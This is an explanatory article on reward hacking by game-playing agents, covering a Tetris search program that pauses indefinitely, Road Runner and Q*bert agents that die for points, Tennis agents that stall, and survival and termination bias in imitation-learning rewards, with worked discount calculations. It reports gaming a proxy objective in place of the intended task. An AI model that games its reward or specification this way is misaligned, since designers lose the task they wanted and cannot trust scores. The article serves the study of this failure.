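# Reward hacking by game-playing agents: pausing, dying and circling for points

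## What is a game-playing agent trying to do?

In machine learning, reward hacking means getting a high reward without doing the task the designers had in mind. Many of the best-known examples come from video games, which keep a running score that is easy to mistake for the point of the game. One program pauses the game when it is about to lose and leaves it paused, so it never loses. Another lets its character die because dying leads to more points than staying alive. A third, in a racing game, steers in circles over targets that keep reappearing and never finishes the race. To understand why programs do this, one needs to know what quantity they maximise and over what period.

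### Reward and return

An agent is the program that chooses the actions in a game. The game gives it an observation, usually the image on the screen, and the agent picks an action, such as pushing the joystick left. The game then moves forward and returns a new observation and a number called the reward, and the loop repeats. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each situation. An episode is one play of the game, from the start to game over or a time limit. Much of this research uses the Atari 2600, a console from 1977. Its joystick allows 18 actions and its screen refreshes 60 times a second. Most current agents choose an action every fourth frame, or 15 times a second.

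Training tries to make the return as large as possible. In the simplest case the return is the sum of all rewards in the episode. Most learning methods use a discounted sum instead, in which a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step it lies in the future:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

With the common discount factor γ = 0.99, a reward of 1,000 points 500 steps ahead (about 33 seconds of play) adds 1,000 × 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 6.6 points to the return, less than 10 points earned now would add. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) calls agents with this discount factor fairly myopic, since they optimise only what happens within a dozen or so seconds.

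Under the same formula, one point at every step forever has a finite value of 1/(1 − γ), or 100 points when γ = 0.99. The formula also discounts losses. With the same γ, a 100-point penalty delayed by 500 steps counts as a loss of about 0.66 points today, so an agent that faces a loss benefits just by delaying it.

Researchers usually report the plain score rather than the discounted sum. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, points out that this is a different objective from the one most agents optimise, and that the best policy under one discount factor need not be the best under another. The mismatch has a practical justification, because agents that maximise the discounted sum generally get better undiscounted scores too, according to Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*. Still, the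 agent's goal could be either the discounted sum or the plain score, even before we consider what the designers intended.

### The score as a stand-in

For Atari games, designers usually reward an agent at each step with the change in score since the last one. This approach goes back to *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012). The paper describes the ALE, software built around an emulator, which is a program that imitates the old console on a modern computer. The ALE reads the score from the running game. Bellemare and colleagues tested their first agents on 55 games, and the suite now holds around 60.

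Using a game's own score as the reward lets one program face dozens of different games through a single interface, without anyone having to write a reward function for each. The scoring rules also come from professional game designers who had no stake in any learning algorithm. Castro counts this independence as a protection against faulty rewards and reward hacking, but it only protects against researchers who tune the reward to suit a favourite method. Machado and colleagues warn that in some games an agent can maximise its score by getting stuck in a loop of small rewards while ignoring what human players would consider the main goal. A score written for people relies on them already knowing that they are meant to reach the finish line in a race, and that they are not meant to stand at the baseline holding the ball in tennis.

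An agent's intended task is what its designers wanted it to do, whether or not the reward expresses it. The score is a proxy, a measurable quantity that researchers use in place of that task. Reward hacking is possible because the two can differ. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) uses its title as the name for reward hacking, which it defines as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". The specification here includes the training environment and any intermediate rewards (reward shaping) as well as the final reward. Theorists have since proposed formal definitions that compare how the proxy and the true objective rank policies, but the plain definition is enough to recognise a case.

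An agent can also play badly because it is stuck at a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves, although a quite different policy would earn more. This can happen in Tennis. An agent that never serves loses no points and scores zero. If it starts to serve now and then, it loses rallies and its score falls below zero. Only a long run of competent play would bring the score above zero, and small changes to a policy of standing still do not produce competent play. In tests by Bellemare and colleagues, a policy of taking no action beat every learning agent they tried in Tennis, Double Dunk and Journey Escape. Yet the Tennis score does rank a good player above one that never serves, so an agent that seems to be exploiting the scoring may only have failed to find a better policy.

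### Learning, evolving and searching

Popular accounts tend to describe all the famous cases as reinforcement learning. In fact they come from three different kinds of optimisation.

In reinforcement learning, the agent plays, receives rewards step by step, and adjusts its policy as it goes. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu et al., 2013) introduced the landmark system, DQN (deep Q-network). DQN trains a neural network to estimate the discounted return that would follow each action in the current situation. After a step, training moves the estimate for the action taken towards the reward just received plus γ times the highest estimate for the next situation. The agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes acts at random to explore. The standard training run became 200 million frames, about 38 days of continuous play.

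An evolution strategy does not evaluate individual steps. *Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) used a very simple one to train a policy network with about 1.7 million parameters on eight Atari games. In each round, the method made 798 copies of the network, added random noise to each copy's parameters, let each copy play one episode, and ranked the copies by final score. A weighted average of the best 50 became the starting point for the next round. There is no discount factor, so points in the last minute count as much as points in the first, and a policy that gives something up early for a larger gain later gets full credit for the net gain in the ranking.

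A search program can play well without learning, because the ALE can save the complete state of the emulator and restore it later. The program tries a sequence of actions, reads the score, returns to the saved state and tries another. There are too many possible futures to try them all. With 18 actions at each of 60 frames, an exhaustive search one second ahead takes about 10⁷⁵ simulated steps. When Bellemare and colleagues expanded all futures evenly, their program could search about a third of a second ahead. A second method, called UCT, concentrates on the branches that look promising, and it did far better. In the game Asterix it scored 290,700 points, against 987 for the best learning agent, but it took roughly 15 seconds of computation per action. A search program can use a trick without any past experience of it, because it can press a button in a saved copy of the game and check how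 the score changes.

The Tetris program that paused was a search program. An evolution strategy produced the Q\*bert agent that died for points, while reinforcement learning produced the Road Runner agent that did the same and the boat that went in circles. These methods weigh future events differently. A search program gives no direct weight to anything beyond its horizon, a discounting learner gives distant events very little, and an evolution strategy of the kind just described counts everything up to the end of the episode in full.

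### Clipped rewards, lost lives and the step cap

Published descriptions of an agent usually say that it "maximises the score". Three conventions of training often make this inaccurate.

Some games give single points and others give thousands, which makes it hard to train on all of them with the same settings. Mnih and colleagues therefore clipped rewards during training, replacing every positive reward with +1 and every negative reward with −1. They acknowledged that this could hurt the agent's performance, since it could no longer tell a large reward from a small one. In Ms. Pac-Man, eating a ghost can earn as much as 1,600 points, but after clipping it earns +1, the same as a pellet. Van Hasselt and colleagues observed that in most games, an agent trained with clipping optimises the frequency of rewards rather than their sum.

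They tested the effect of clipping by removing it and letting the learning algorithm rescale its own targets. In Ms. Pac-Man, the unclipped agent learned to hunt ghosts and scored higher than the clipped agent. In Time Pilot, it went straight for the valuable mothership, as a person might, and scored lower than the clipped agent, which shot at anything that moved. The unclipped agent did at least as well as the clipped one in 32 of 57 games. So clipping can completely change how an agent plays without much changing its overall results, and a table of scores will not show the change in play. The convention is still in use. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) describes Atari experiments that train on clipped rewards and report raw scores.

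Clipping also limits how strongly a designer can discourage anything. With γ = 0.99, the clipped return can reach 100, while the largest penalty for any single event is 1. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) report this problem in Space Invaders, where they could not make the penalty for a forbidden action larger than the rewards an agent might collect.

The next convention is whether losing a life ends the episode. Many Atari games give the player several lives and end only when the last one is lost. The 2015 version of DQN ended each training episode at the first lost life but played full games in evaluation. An agent that earns one point per step has a discounted future reward of 100 points at γ = 0.99. If losing a life ends the episode, the agent loses all 100 by dying. If the game continues and the agent is earning again after 50 steps, its future reward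 is 0.99⁵⁰ × 100 ≈ 61 points, a loss of about 39. If the new life begins in a place with more points to collect, dying may leave its future reward unchanged or even increase it.

Researchers disagree about whether an episode should end when the agent loses a life or only at game over. Ending it at a lost life can teach the agent to avoid death, but *Dopamine* (2018), the paper that introduced a software library of that name, relays the objection that the agent then cannot learn the true consequences of losing a life. Machado and colleagues recommend ending episodes only at game over, partly because a count of lives is information specific to each game. Castro found that two popular libraries end the episode at a lost life by default and two others do not, and that the choice can have a large effect on performance. Saunders and colleagues used a third approach for their Space Invaders agent,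 which received an end-of-episode signal at a lost life while the game continued. Chrabaszcz and colleagues let episodes run through all the lives so that their method could find strategies that span several of them, and it found one that involved dying on purpose.

Finally, the step cap is the maximum number of steps an episode can last. The ALE offered one from the start because a few games might otherwise never end. Bellemare and colleagues gave the example of an agent that never serves in Tennis. They stopped play after 5 minutes, or 18,000 frames, while many later papers allowed 30 minutes. The cap largely determines the score of an agent that never dies. At ten points a second, such an agent collects 3,000 points in 5 minutes and 18,000 in 30. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, found this pattern in easy games such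 as Atlantis, where several algorithms had almost identical published scores because they had all reached the time limit.

They also argued that the cap fails at its original purpose, since agents in Tennis learn to do nothing with or without it. They proposed letting episodes run for up to 100 hours and stopping any episode after five minutes without a reward. That rule would stop an agent that refuses to serve, but not one that circles over reappearing targets, which collects a reward every few seconds and could continue for the full 100 hours.

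## Why did a Tetris program pause the game and leave it paused?

The programmer Tom Murphy described the pausing Tetris program in *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (2013). He presented the paper at SIGBOVIK, a conference for joke research, but assured his readers that the work was real. He wanted to automate games for the Nintendo Entertainment System (NES), a 1980s console, without writing anything specific to each game. One program, learnfun, infers an objective from a short recording of a person playing. A second program, playfun, then searches for button presses that increase the objective.

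### An objective made of rising numbers

The NES has 2,048 bytes of general-purpose memory, each holding a number from 0 to 255. Some of these bytes store the player's position, the number of lives or the score. Murphy assumed that winning always means some value in memory goes up. His programs read only the memory, not the picture or the sound.

A single byte is often not enough to track progress. In Super Mario Bros., one byte holds the world and another the level, so when the player advances from World 1-4 to World 2-1, the level byte falls from 4 to 1. A lexicographic ordering solves this by comparing bytes the way alphabetical order compares letters. It compares the first bytes, and the second only if the first are equal, so (1, 4) comes before (2, 1). In general, memory A ranks below memory B if A has the smaller number at the first listed location where they differ.

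To build an ordering, learnfun adds one memory location at a time, choosing at random among those that keep the ordering's value from ever falling across the recorded memories. It stops when no location qualifies. Since any single ordering may be useless, learnfun builds many: 50 from the whole recording, three from each tenth of it, and others from frames spaced 100, 250 or 1,000 apart. It then weights each ordering by how much its value rose between the start and the end of the recording.

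Murphy describes the ideal ordering as one that begins at its lowest value, ends at its highest and rises steadily in between. Many games keep a counter that fits this description perfectly because it goes up by one every frame, whatever the player does. Learnfun cannot distinguish such a counter from progress. When Murphy plotted the objectives learnfun inferred for Tetris, some appeared to be frame counters, which climbed smoothly through the entire recording.

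### Searching from saved states

The first version of playfun tried all 256 button combinations at every frame and kept the best. Mario twitched on the spot, because one frame of input rarely affects progress on the next. Murphy therefore cut his recorded inputs into chunks of ten frames, which he called motifs, and built longer sequences out of them. The finished program keeps 40 of these sequences, or "futures", each between 50 and 800 frames long (about 1 to 13 seconds). It repeats the following steps:

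1. It takes the first ten frames of each future as a possible next move.
2. It restores the saved game, plays one of these moves, and then tries out all the futures from the resulting position. It does the same for every other move.
3. It compares the memory at the end of each trial with the memory at the start, and commits to the move with the most promising results.
4. It throws out the worst futures, replaces them with random sequences or altered copies of the best one, and starts again.

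Testing each of 40 moves with each of 40 futures takes about 1,600 trials for each sixth of a second of play. On a fast desktop computer, an hour of searching produced about 16 seconds of play.

Stalling was a problem well before Tetris. An early version judged a position by the worst of several random futures, so Mario jumped over enemies well but hesitated in front of medium-sized pits. Murphy points out that Mario can avoid danger by standing at the start of the level until the clock runs out. Later versions sometimes filled every future with the motif "press no buttons", because waiting raised the frame counters and the music cursor, a value that tracks the position in the soundtrack. Murphy responded by capping the weight of any one motif and keeping a few futures completely random. This made it harder for the program to do nothing, but it could still pause the game with a single press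 of the Start button.

### Why the pause won in Tetris

Playfun placed Tetris pieces worse than randomly and never completed a line. Murphy suspected that it stacked pieces as fast as possible because the few points for placing each one counted as progress. (According to *Nintendo NES Tetris bugs and mechanics explained*, a guide to the game's code, a piece that clears no line earns points only if the player has pushed it down with the down button.) When the stack had nearly reached the top, playfun avoided losing by pausing the game right before the next piece would have ended it, and left it paused.

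The program could pause because its motifs included the Start button, which pauses a game in progress. Tetris opens with several menus, and the recording included the Start presses a player uses to get through them. Learnfun turned these presses into motifs along with the ordinary moves.

By this point, continuing to play would have lost the game. A game of NES Tetris ends when a piece locks in place while overlapping filled squares, which happens when the stack is so high that a new piece appears on top of it. Playfun's trials ran up to 13 seconds ahead, so they could reach that ending. Murphy thought this was probably why the play briefly looked more sensible as the screen filled up. A new game starts with a score of zero, so any future that continued past the game over into a new game would lower the objectives that included the score.

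During a pause, the score stays the same while some other numbers probably keep rising. Murphy suggests this explanation for another game, Bubble Bobble, where the music cursor keeps advancing while the game is paused. For Tetris it is an inference, but evidence from speedrunners shows that at least part of the memory changes during a pause. trapmix21 (2021), in *Submission #7265*, demonstrated that a player can change which piece comes up by pausing for the right number of frames. Notes on a record score at TASVideos, a site for speedruns made with emulator tools, also describe waiting in a pause to get the desired piece.

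The speedrunners exploit the game's random number, which the game scrambles at least once per frame, according to *Applying Artificial Intelligence to Nintendo Tetris*. A frame counter would look like steady progress, unlike the random number, which jumps up and down. Data Crystal's *Tetris (NES, Nintendo)/RAM map* lists a frame counter that seems to take up two bytes. If it keeps running during a pause, it can rise for 65,536 frames, or about 18 minutes, before it returns to zero.

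A simplified example shows how this favours pausing. Suppose the objectives that follow clocks have a total weight of 3, and those that include the score have a total weight of 7. A future in which the game ends gains 3 and loses 7, for a total of −4. A paused future gains 3 and loses nothing. A future with good play would gain 10, but by then the search had none to choose from. The program therefore pauses, and it makes the same choice each time it considers its next ten frames. Nothing in the program ends this loop, so the game stays paused until someone stops the search.

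Playfun received no reward and did not improve over many games, although common retellings say that an AI "learned" to pause the game to avoid losing. The learning took place beforehand, when learnfun inferred an objective from a recording of Murphy playing. That objective was a weighted collection of numbers that had gone up as Murphy played, and nobody gave playfun the goal of surviving. During play, playfun adjusted only the weights of its motifs and its stock of futures. Murphy's abstract for a Strange Loop conference talk likewise describes one program that deduces what winning is and a second that searches for button presses.

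### A pause that helped

In Bubble Bobble, the player controls a dinosaur that traps monsters in bubbles. Entering the game takes two presses of Start, and the second one ended up among the motifs. On its last life, with monsters closing in, playfun paused the game for about 1,000 frames, then unpaused and killed three monsters in quick succession. It got further than Murphy had in his recording.

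A thousand-frame pause lasts about 17 seconds on the console, but it gave playfun 100 more rounds of search, or roughly an hour of computing. The monsters stood still while the program used up its bad futures and generated new ones, until it happened to generate a good one. The pause served the intended task by giving the program more time to find a way out.

The Tetris program also kept generating new futures while it was paused, but these were less likely to help. The stack had already reached the top, and the game chooses each piece one turn in advance, so pausing could not change the next piece. This may explain why one pause ended and the other did not, though Murphy does not discuss the difference.

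Murphy found the pausing annoying and could have prevented it by taking away the Start button, but he wrote that he did not "feel good about simply blacklisting it". He wanted a method that needed no knowledge of the particular game, and the button had been useful in Bubble Bobble. He suggested letting the program skip a turn instead, so that it could search for longer without pressing anything. This would replace the useful pause in Bubble Bobble, but it could make matters worse in Tetris. The emulator moves forward only when it receives an input, so a program that could skip any number of turns could stay on the same frame for ever.

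### What a delayed loss costs

Discounting can favor stalling even if a trained agent's reward doesn't depend on time, because it shrinks future losses. If waiting carries no penalty, a loss of L points delayed by T steps reduces the discounted return by only L × γᵀ, which is under 1% of L in the earlier example of 500 steps at γ = 0.99. The same delay helps less when γ is higher. At γ = 0.999, about 61% of L remains after 500 steps.

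Designers can discourage stalling by charging a cost c for every step. Waiting T steps and then losing costs

C(T) = c × (1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ) + L × γᵀ

The first part is the total cost of waiting, and the second is the discounted loss. With L = 100 and γ = 0.99, the totals are as follows:

| Cost per step | Lose now | Lose after 500 steps | Wait for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 10.6 | 10 |
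| 0.5 | 100 | 50.3 | 50 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 199.3 | 200 |

The threshold is c = L × (1 − γ), which is 1 point per step in this example. Below it, each extra step of delay reduces the total penalty, so the best policy is to wait forever. A small penalty per step therefore increases the penalty for stalling but doesn't prevent it. Above the threshold, the best policy is to lose immediately, so a penalty per step can make dying attractive.

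These figures assume that the agent is certain to lose if it plays on. If it has some chance of winning, a smaller penalty per step may be enough to make it prefer playing to stalling. But an agent rarely wins early in training, so its estimates may be close to those in the table.

A step cap also lets an agent avoid a loss completely by stalling until the episode ends, if reaching the cap brings no further penalty. This matters most for a method that does not discount, such as the evolution strategy described earlier, because without a cap it gains nothing by postponing a loss. With a cap of 5 minutes, or 4,500 actions at 15 per second, the total penalty for stalling to the end is 4,500 × c, which is less than a loss of 100 points if c is below about 0.022. With a cap of 30 minutes, c must be below about 0.004.

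One could also penalize the agent for leaving the game unfinished. If reaching the cap brings the same penalty as losing, an agent that does not discount gains nothing by stalling. But for an agent with γ = 0.99, a penalty 4,500 steps away has almost no weight at the start of the game, so discounting weakens this penalty just as it weakens the penalty for losing.

For a search program such as playfun, what matters instead is how far ahead it looks. Murphy noted that the longest futures it tried had to cover the time between Mario's death and his reappearance, or the program could not properly avoid death. Mario's death barely changes the game's memory until the game sends him back to an earlier point, so a shorter search would miss most of the lost progress.

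### Stalling by trained agents

Atari Tennis is the clearest case of a trained agent stalling, and the usual example is the refusal to serve described earlier. Toromanoff and colleagues attribute the stalling to random exploration, which produces far more negative rewards than positive ones in Tennis and in the jungle game Pitfall.

*Investigating Recurrence and Eligibility Traces in Deep Q-Networks* (2017) reports a different kind of stalling in Tennis, where the score is the difference between the points each side has won and ranges from −24 to 24. The researchers watched a DQN agent's test games and saw it hit the ball back and forth with its opponent until the timer ran out. Its scores fluctuated between −24 and 0, depending on how many points it had lost before it settled into the rally.

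Such a rally is hard to leave because the agent loses points while it learns to attack. If it tries to win the point and succeeds with probability p, it gains p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points on average. A beginner that succeeds 30% of the time loses an average of 0.4 points per attempt, while the endless rally leaves the score unchanged. Attacking is better than rallying only once the agent succeeds more than half the time, and it has to practise attacking to get that good.

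The researchers suspected that the delay between a good shot and the point it wins made this harder to learn. They tested eligibility traces, which pass credit for a reward back over many earlier steps at once. In one comparison, an agent with traces reached 20 points after 27 rounds of training, while an agent without them never got above zero. Both agents were trying to maximize the same score, so the objective did not force the agent to stall.

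Stalling is also easy to confuse with cautious play that wins. *Learning Tennis Strategy Through Curriculum-Based Dueling Double Deep Q-Networks* (2025) trained agents in a tennis simulation against an opponent whose shots were partly random. Losing carried a 1-point penalty, and attacking shots were riskier than safe ones. The agents settled on defensive play, which won a high share of matches, though the researchers considered it unrealistic as tennis. Defensive play can win whenever the opponent makes more mistakes than the agent. If the opponent misses 5% of its shots and a defensive agent misses 2%, the agent wins about 70% of rallies just by returning the ball.

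## Why would an agent let its character die?

In most Atari games, losing a life does not lower the score. It only leaves the player fewer chances to earn points later, so an agent that maximises the score has reason to give up a life whenever it gets more points in return. In Road Runner, dying sends the character back to an easier part of the game. In Q\*bert, the character can kill an enemy as it dies, and the points for the enemy earn it a new life. Dying can also save an agent from further losses if the designers penalise it for every step it takes.

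Many deaths occur simply because the agent has not learned to survive. In the submarine game Seaquest, most of the agents that Chrabaszcz and colleagues evolved dived to the bottom of the sea and shot left and right until they ran out of oxygen. They did not detect the lack of oxygen, and they gained nothing by dying. To show that an agent dies for points, one has to show that it earns more by dying than it would by playing on at its current skill level.

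### Road Runner: back to an easier level

In Road Runner, the player controls a cartoon bird constantly chased by a coyote. The bird earns points by eating birdseed and knocking out the coyote, and loses a life mainly by touching the coyote. On level 1, the bird can easily avoid this by running away. Yet Saunders and colleagues describe agents that learn to get themselves killed there at a precise moment. The game then makes them repeat part of level 1, where they earn more points than on level 2, which takes a long time to master.

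The agent kills itself at the end of level 1 so that it can collect that level's points a second time. The usual explanation, that it does this to avoid losing on level 2, does not work because the agent loses a life by dying on either level.

A small model shows when this pays. Suppose the agent earns *a* points per step while repeating level 1 and *b* points per step on level 2, and suppose it earns nothing for *d* steps after a death. If both sources of points last a long time, dying gives the higher discounted return when

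a × γᵈ > b

Saunders and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99 for their Road Runner agent. With a delay of 50 steps, γᵈ is about 0.61, so dying is worthwhile if level 1 yields at least 1.65 times as many points per step as level 2. The difference could easily be that large while the agent is still a beginner on level 2.

The model does not account for the limited number of lives. At this discount factor, the omission matters little while the end of the game is far off, because rewards 500 or more steps away count for less than 1% of their value. But it matters a great deal on the last life, when dying ends the game at once. A person who wants a high final score has a much stronger reason to save lives for later than the agent does.

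Saunders and colleagues call the behaviour a local optimum that a human player would never be stuck in. Suppose that repeating level 1 earns 10 points per step, and that level 2 earns a beginner 4 and a skilled player 15. Allowing for the delay, repeating level 1 is worth about 6 points per step, which is still more than 4, so the beginner does better by dying. But an agent that keeps dying on level 1 gets no practice on level 2, so it never learns to earn 15 there.

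The best evidence that the agent was dying for points came from an attempt to prevent the deaths. One of the researchers watched an agent for 4.5 hours and blocked any action that would have made it lose a life on level 1. The team then trained a second network to do the blocking by imitating these decisions. Deaths were rare at first, but after 16 million frames they were almost as frequent as for an agent with no supervision. Videos showed the agent moving along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting there for the coyote to kill it. The agent had found a new way to die, because the blocking network still prevented the usual one but probably didn't recognise the danger in this unusual position.

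The death rate had also jumped a few times earlier in training, but the reward fell each time, and the researchers did not count these jumps as cases of the exploit. Comparing deaths with reward could help with other games too, since an agent that dies by mistake should earn less when it dies more often.

### What the earlier paper reports

Saunders and colleagues wrote that deep reinforcement learning agents were already known to find the exploit, and they cited *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016). That paper sorts Atari games by how hard they are to explore. It lists Road Runner as one of eight games in which simple random exploration finds a "score exploit", a way to maximise the score without achieving the game's stated objective. The list does not mention dying or repeating a level, so the description of the deaths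 comes from Saunders and colleagues.

The two papers also describe the exploit differently. Bellemare and colleagues consider score exploits optimal under the ALE's scoring, though uninteresting to people, which would mean the score is at fault. Saunders and colleagues consider the exploit only a local optimum. If they are right, a better player would earn more without it, and the agent has failed to learn.

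Some results in the 2016 paper favour the second view. Bellemare and colleagues trained agents with A3C, in which many copies of an agent play in parallel and update a shared policy. They also trained a version with an exploration bonus, an extra reward for reaching screens the agent had rarely seen. After 200 million frames, the bonus had raised the average Road Runner score from 36,934 to 49,030 in one version of the test and from 41,059 to 50,646 in another. So the agents without the bonus had not found the best policy available. This evidence is indirect because the paper does not describe how any of these agents played Road Runner.

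Ending each training episode at a lost life would remove the incentive to repeat level 1, but it can hurt performance in other games. Bellemare and colleagues report that their agent with the exploration bonus averaged 1,127 points in Montezuma's Revenge, a game of trap-filled rooms, when episodes continued after a lost life and 142.5 when they ended there. They point out that losing a life in most games is very different from starting again.

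### Q\*bert: trading a life for points

In Q\*bert, the player completes a level by hopping between platforms to change the colour of all of them. One policy that Chrabaszcz and colleagues evolved collects some points at the beginning and then stops working on the level. It waits until an enemy, a purple spring, is next to it and jumps off the edge. The enemy follows and dies too. The agent loses a life, but killing the enemy earns enough points for an extra one, and the agent keeps repeating the cycle.

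The price of a life determines how long this can continue. If each jump earns P points and the game awards an extra life for every L points, a jump costs one life and returns P/L of a life. An agent that starts with n lives can then jump about

n / (1 − P/L)

times before it runs out. With three lives, it gets 6 jumps if each one pays for half a life and 30 if each pays for nine tenths. Once a jump pays for a whole life, the supply never runs out and only the step cap ends the game. The policy in Q\*bert appears to have reached that point.

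Several features of the experiment made it possible to find this policy. The researchers trained each method on each game three times, using 400 processors for 10 hours per run. One processor tested the current policy while the other 399 evaluated two altered copies each. Episodes continued after a death, for up to 25,000 steps. The researchers also didn't clip the rewards. Clipping would have made killing the enemy count for no more than any other event that earns points, so the jump would have looked like a poor use of a life.

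Unclipped rewards also affected play in other games. In Space Invaders, the best agent hit the valuable mothership every time it appeared. In Alien, the agent picked up an item that made it invincible and went to where enemies appear to kill them for points, but it could not tell when the invincibility ran out. Chrabaszcz and colleagues note that agents sometimes pursued large rewards at the expense of the main objective.

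An evolution strategy is probably not needed to find the Q\*bert cycle. The points for the enemy arrive soon after the jump, so even a learner with a discount factor of 0.99 would give them nearly full weight. But the learner would have to discover the trick by chance while exploring, when the enemy was in exactly the right place.

Chrabaszcz and colleagues give no score for the policy that jumps off the platforms and do not say which run produced it, so how much the cycle earned is unclear. They tested each final policy in 30 games, and in the main comparison their three Q\*bert runs averaged 263,242, 16,673 and 5,137 points. The first average almost certainly belongs to another policy, which exploited a scoring bug in some of its games. Bellemare and colleagues' ordinary A3C agents averaged about 15,000 and 19,200 points in Q\*bert in two versions of the test. If the jumping policy came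 from one of the two lower runs, its average was either similar to theirs or much lower.

### Dying to stop the penalties

Neither Road Runner nor Q\*bert penalizes the player for taking time. If designers do penalize every step, the agent may have a reason to end the episode by any means available.

Imagine a wolf that hunts sheep in a field with boulders. Catching a sheep earns a reward G, and each step costs c. Hitting a boulder kills the wolf and costs K. A hunt takes T steps and succeeds with probability p, and the episode ends after the hunt whether or not it succeeds. Without discounting, the average return from hunting is pG − cT, while running straight into a boulder returns −K. Dying at once therefore pays when

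pG − cT < −K, or p < (cT − K)/G

With G = 10, c = 0.1, T = 20 and K = 1, the hunt costs 2 points in steps, and dying is better if the wolf succeeds less than 10% of the time. A discount factor of 0.99 hardly changes this threshold. The length of the hunt changes it a great deal:

| Steps in a hunt | Total step cost | Dying at once pays if the success rate is below |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | never pays |
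| 20 | 2 | 10% |
| 50 | 5 | 40% |
| 100 | 10 | 90% |
| 110 | 11 | 100% |

An untrained wolf moves mostly at random and catches very few sheep, so it may well start below the threshold. If training then steers it towards the boulders, it hunts less and has fewer chances to improve. A wolf that succeeded in 90% of 20-step hunts would average 7 points, compared with −1 for hitting a boulder. In that case the reward favours hunting, and a wolf that keeps hitting boulders is stuck at a local optimum. If hunts take 110 steps, even a wolf that never fails gains nothing by hunting, and the problem is the reward itself.

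Raising the penalty for death seems an obvious remedy. In the 20-step example, K = 2 is enough to make dying unattractive at any success rate. But this relies on failed hunts ending harmlessly. If a failed hunt ends at a boulder too, the wolf pays K in either case unless it catches a sheep. Dying at once then pays when

p < cT/(G + K)

The threshold is now 18% for K = 1, 10% for K = 10 and about 2% for K = 100. No value of K brings it to zero, because a wolf that is certain to die anyway avoids further step penalties by dying immediately. Reducing the step penalty also lowers the threshold, but it weakens the incentive to be quick, which the step penalty was meant to provide.

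The wolf comes from a widely shared 2021 story in which Chinese students trained a wolf to catch sheep in a simple game, and it learned to run into boulders instead. No research paper appears to document the game, so the story is an anecdote rather than an experimental result. The calculation shows that it is plausible, because a wolf that rarely caught sheep could have lost fewer points by dying early, even if the learning method worked correctly.

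### Why adding a constant can reverse the choice

A step penalty is the same as subtracting a constant from every reward. This might seem harmless, since it leaves the differences between individual rewards unchanged. If every episode lasts equally long, it is harmless, because the return of every policy falls by the same amount. The trouble starts when the agent's actions determine the length of the episode. Adding a constant b to each of T rewards changes the discounted return by

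b × (1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ)

which grows with T. A positive constant therefore favours long episodes and a negative one favours short ones.

The following table shows how this affects the wolf, with γ = 0.99 and hunts of 20 steps. Under the table's assumptions, an episode ends only when the wolf hits a boulder or finishes a hunt, so a wolf that does neither can wander forever.

| Reward per step | Hit a boulder at once | Hunt, 5% success | Hunt, 100% success | Wander for ever |
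|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | −1 | −1.4 | 6.4 | −10 |
| 0 | −1 | 0.4 | 8.2 | 0 |
| +0.2 | −1 | 4.1 | 11.8 | 20 |

The rewards for catching the sheep and hitting a boulder are the same in every row, but the best strategy changes with the reward per step. A beginner wolf does best by hitting a boulder when the reward is −0.1 per step, and by hunting when it is zero. At +0.2, wandering beats hunting even for a wolf that never misses, because catching the sheep would stop it from earning more points.

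The constant has this effect because it shifts every reward during the episode but not the zero that the agent receives after the episode ends. Continuing to add the constant forever after the end would cancel the effect. At −0.1 per step, every policy would then lose 10 points in total, however long its episode lasted. Hitting a boulder would return −11 and the beginner's hunt about −9.6, so hunting would still be better by the same margin as in the row for zero. However, the step penalty would no longer encourage the wolf to be quick, leaving only the discounting of the sheep's value to do so.

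### The same bias in learned rewards

This problem can arise even if nobody chooses a step penalty. In imitation learning, an agent learns from recordings of an expert instead of a handwritten reward. One common method, GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning), trains a classifier to tell the expert's steps from the agent's. The classifier gives each step a number D between 0 and 1, with higher values for steps that look more like the expert's. The agent's reward increases with D, and training alternates between improving the classifier and the agent.

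The designer still has to choose a formula that turns D into a reward. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) compared the common choices in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*. The formula −log(1 − D) is never negative, so every step adds to the return and the agent benefits from staying in the episode. With log D, which is never positive, the agent benefits from ending the episode because every step lowers the return. Both formulas rank steps in the same order, with the most expert-like at the top.

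Their example has a start, a midpoint and a goal. The expert goes from the start to the midpoint and then to the goal, where the episode ends. Another policy goes back from the midpoint to the start once before finishing. Under the positive formula, the first move earns about 0.3 and the move to the goal about 0.48, while the step back, which the expert never takes, earns close to zero. With γ = 0.99, the returns are

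Expert: 0.30 + 0.99 × 0.48 ≈ 0.77

Detour: 0.30 + 0 + 0.99² × 0.30 + 0.99³ × 0.48 ≈ 1.06

The detour scores higher because it collects the reward for the first move twice and delays the reward for the goal by only two steps. The expert's route would score higher only if the first move earned less than about 0.01. An agent trained on this reward can therefore do better by moving back and forth near the expert's path than by finishing the task, a problem called survival bias.

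*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, a 2020 paper, calls the opposite problem termination bias. Kostrikov and colleagues found it even with a third formula, log D − log(1 − D), which can be positive or negative. Early in training, the classifier easily recognises the agent's clumsy steps and gives them low values of D. At D = 0.1, each step earns about −2.2. Kostrikov and colleagues report that agents commonly end the episode early to avoid more of these penalties, rather than learning to imitate the expert. The imaginary wolf faces the same choice at the start of training, when it can rarely catch a sheep.

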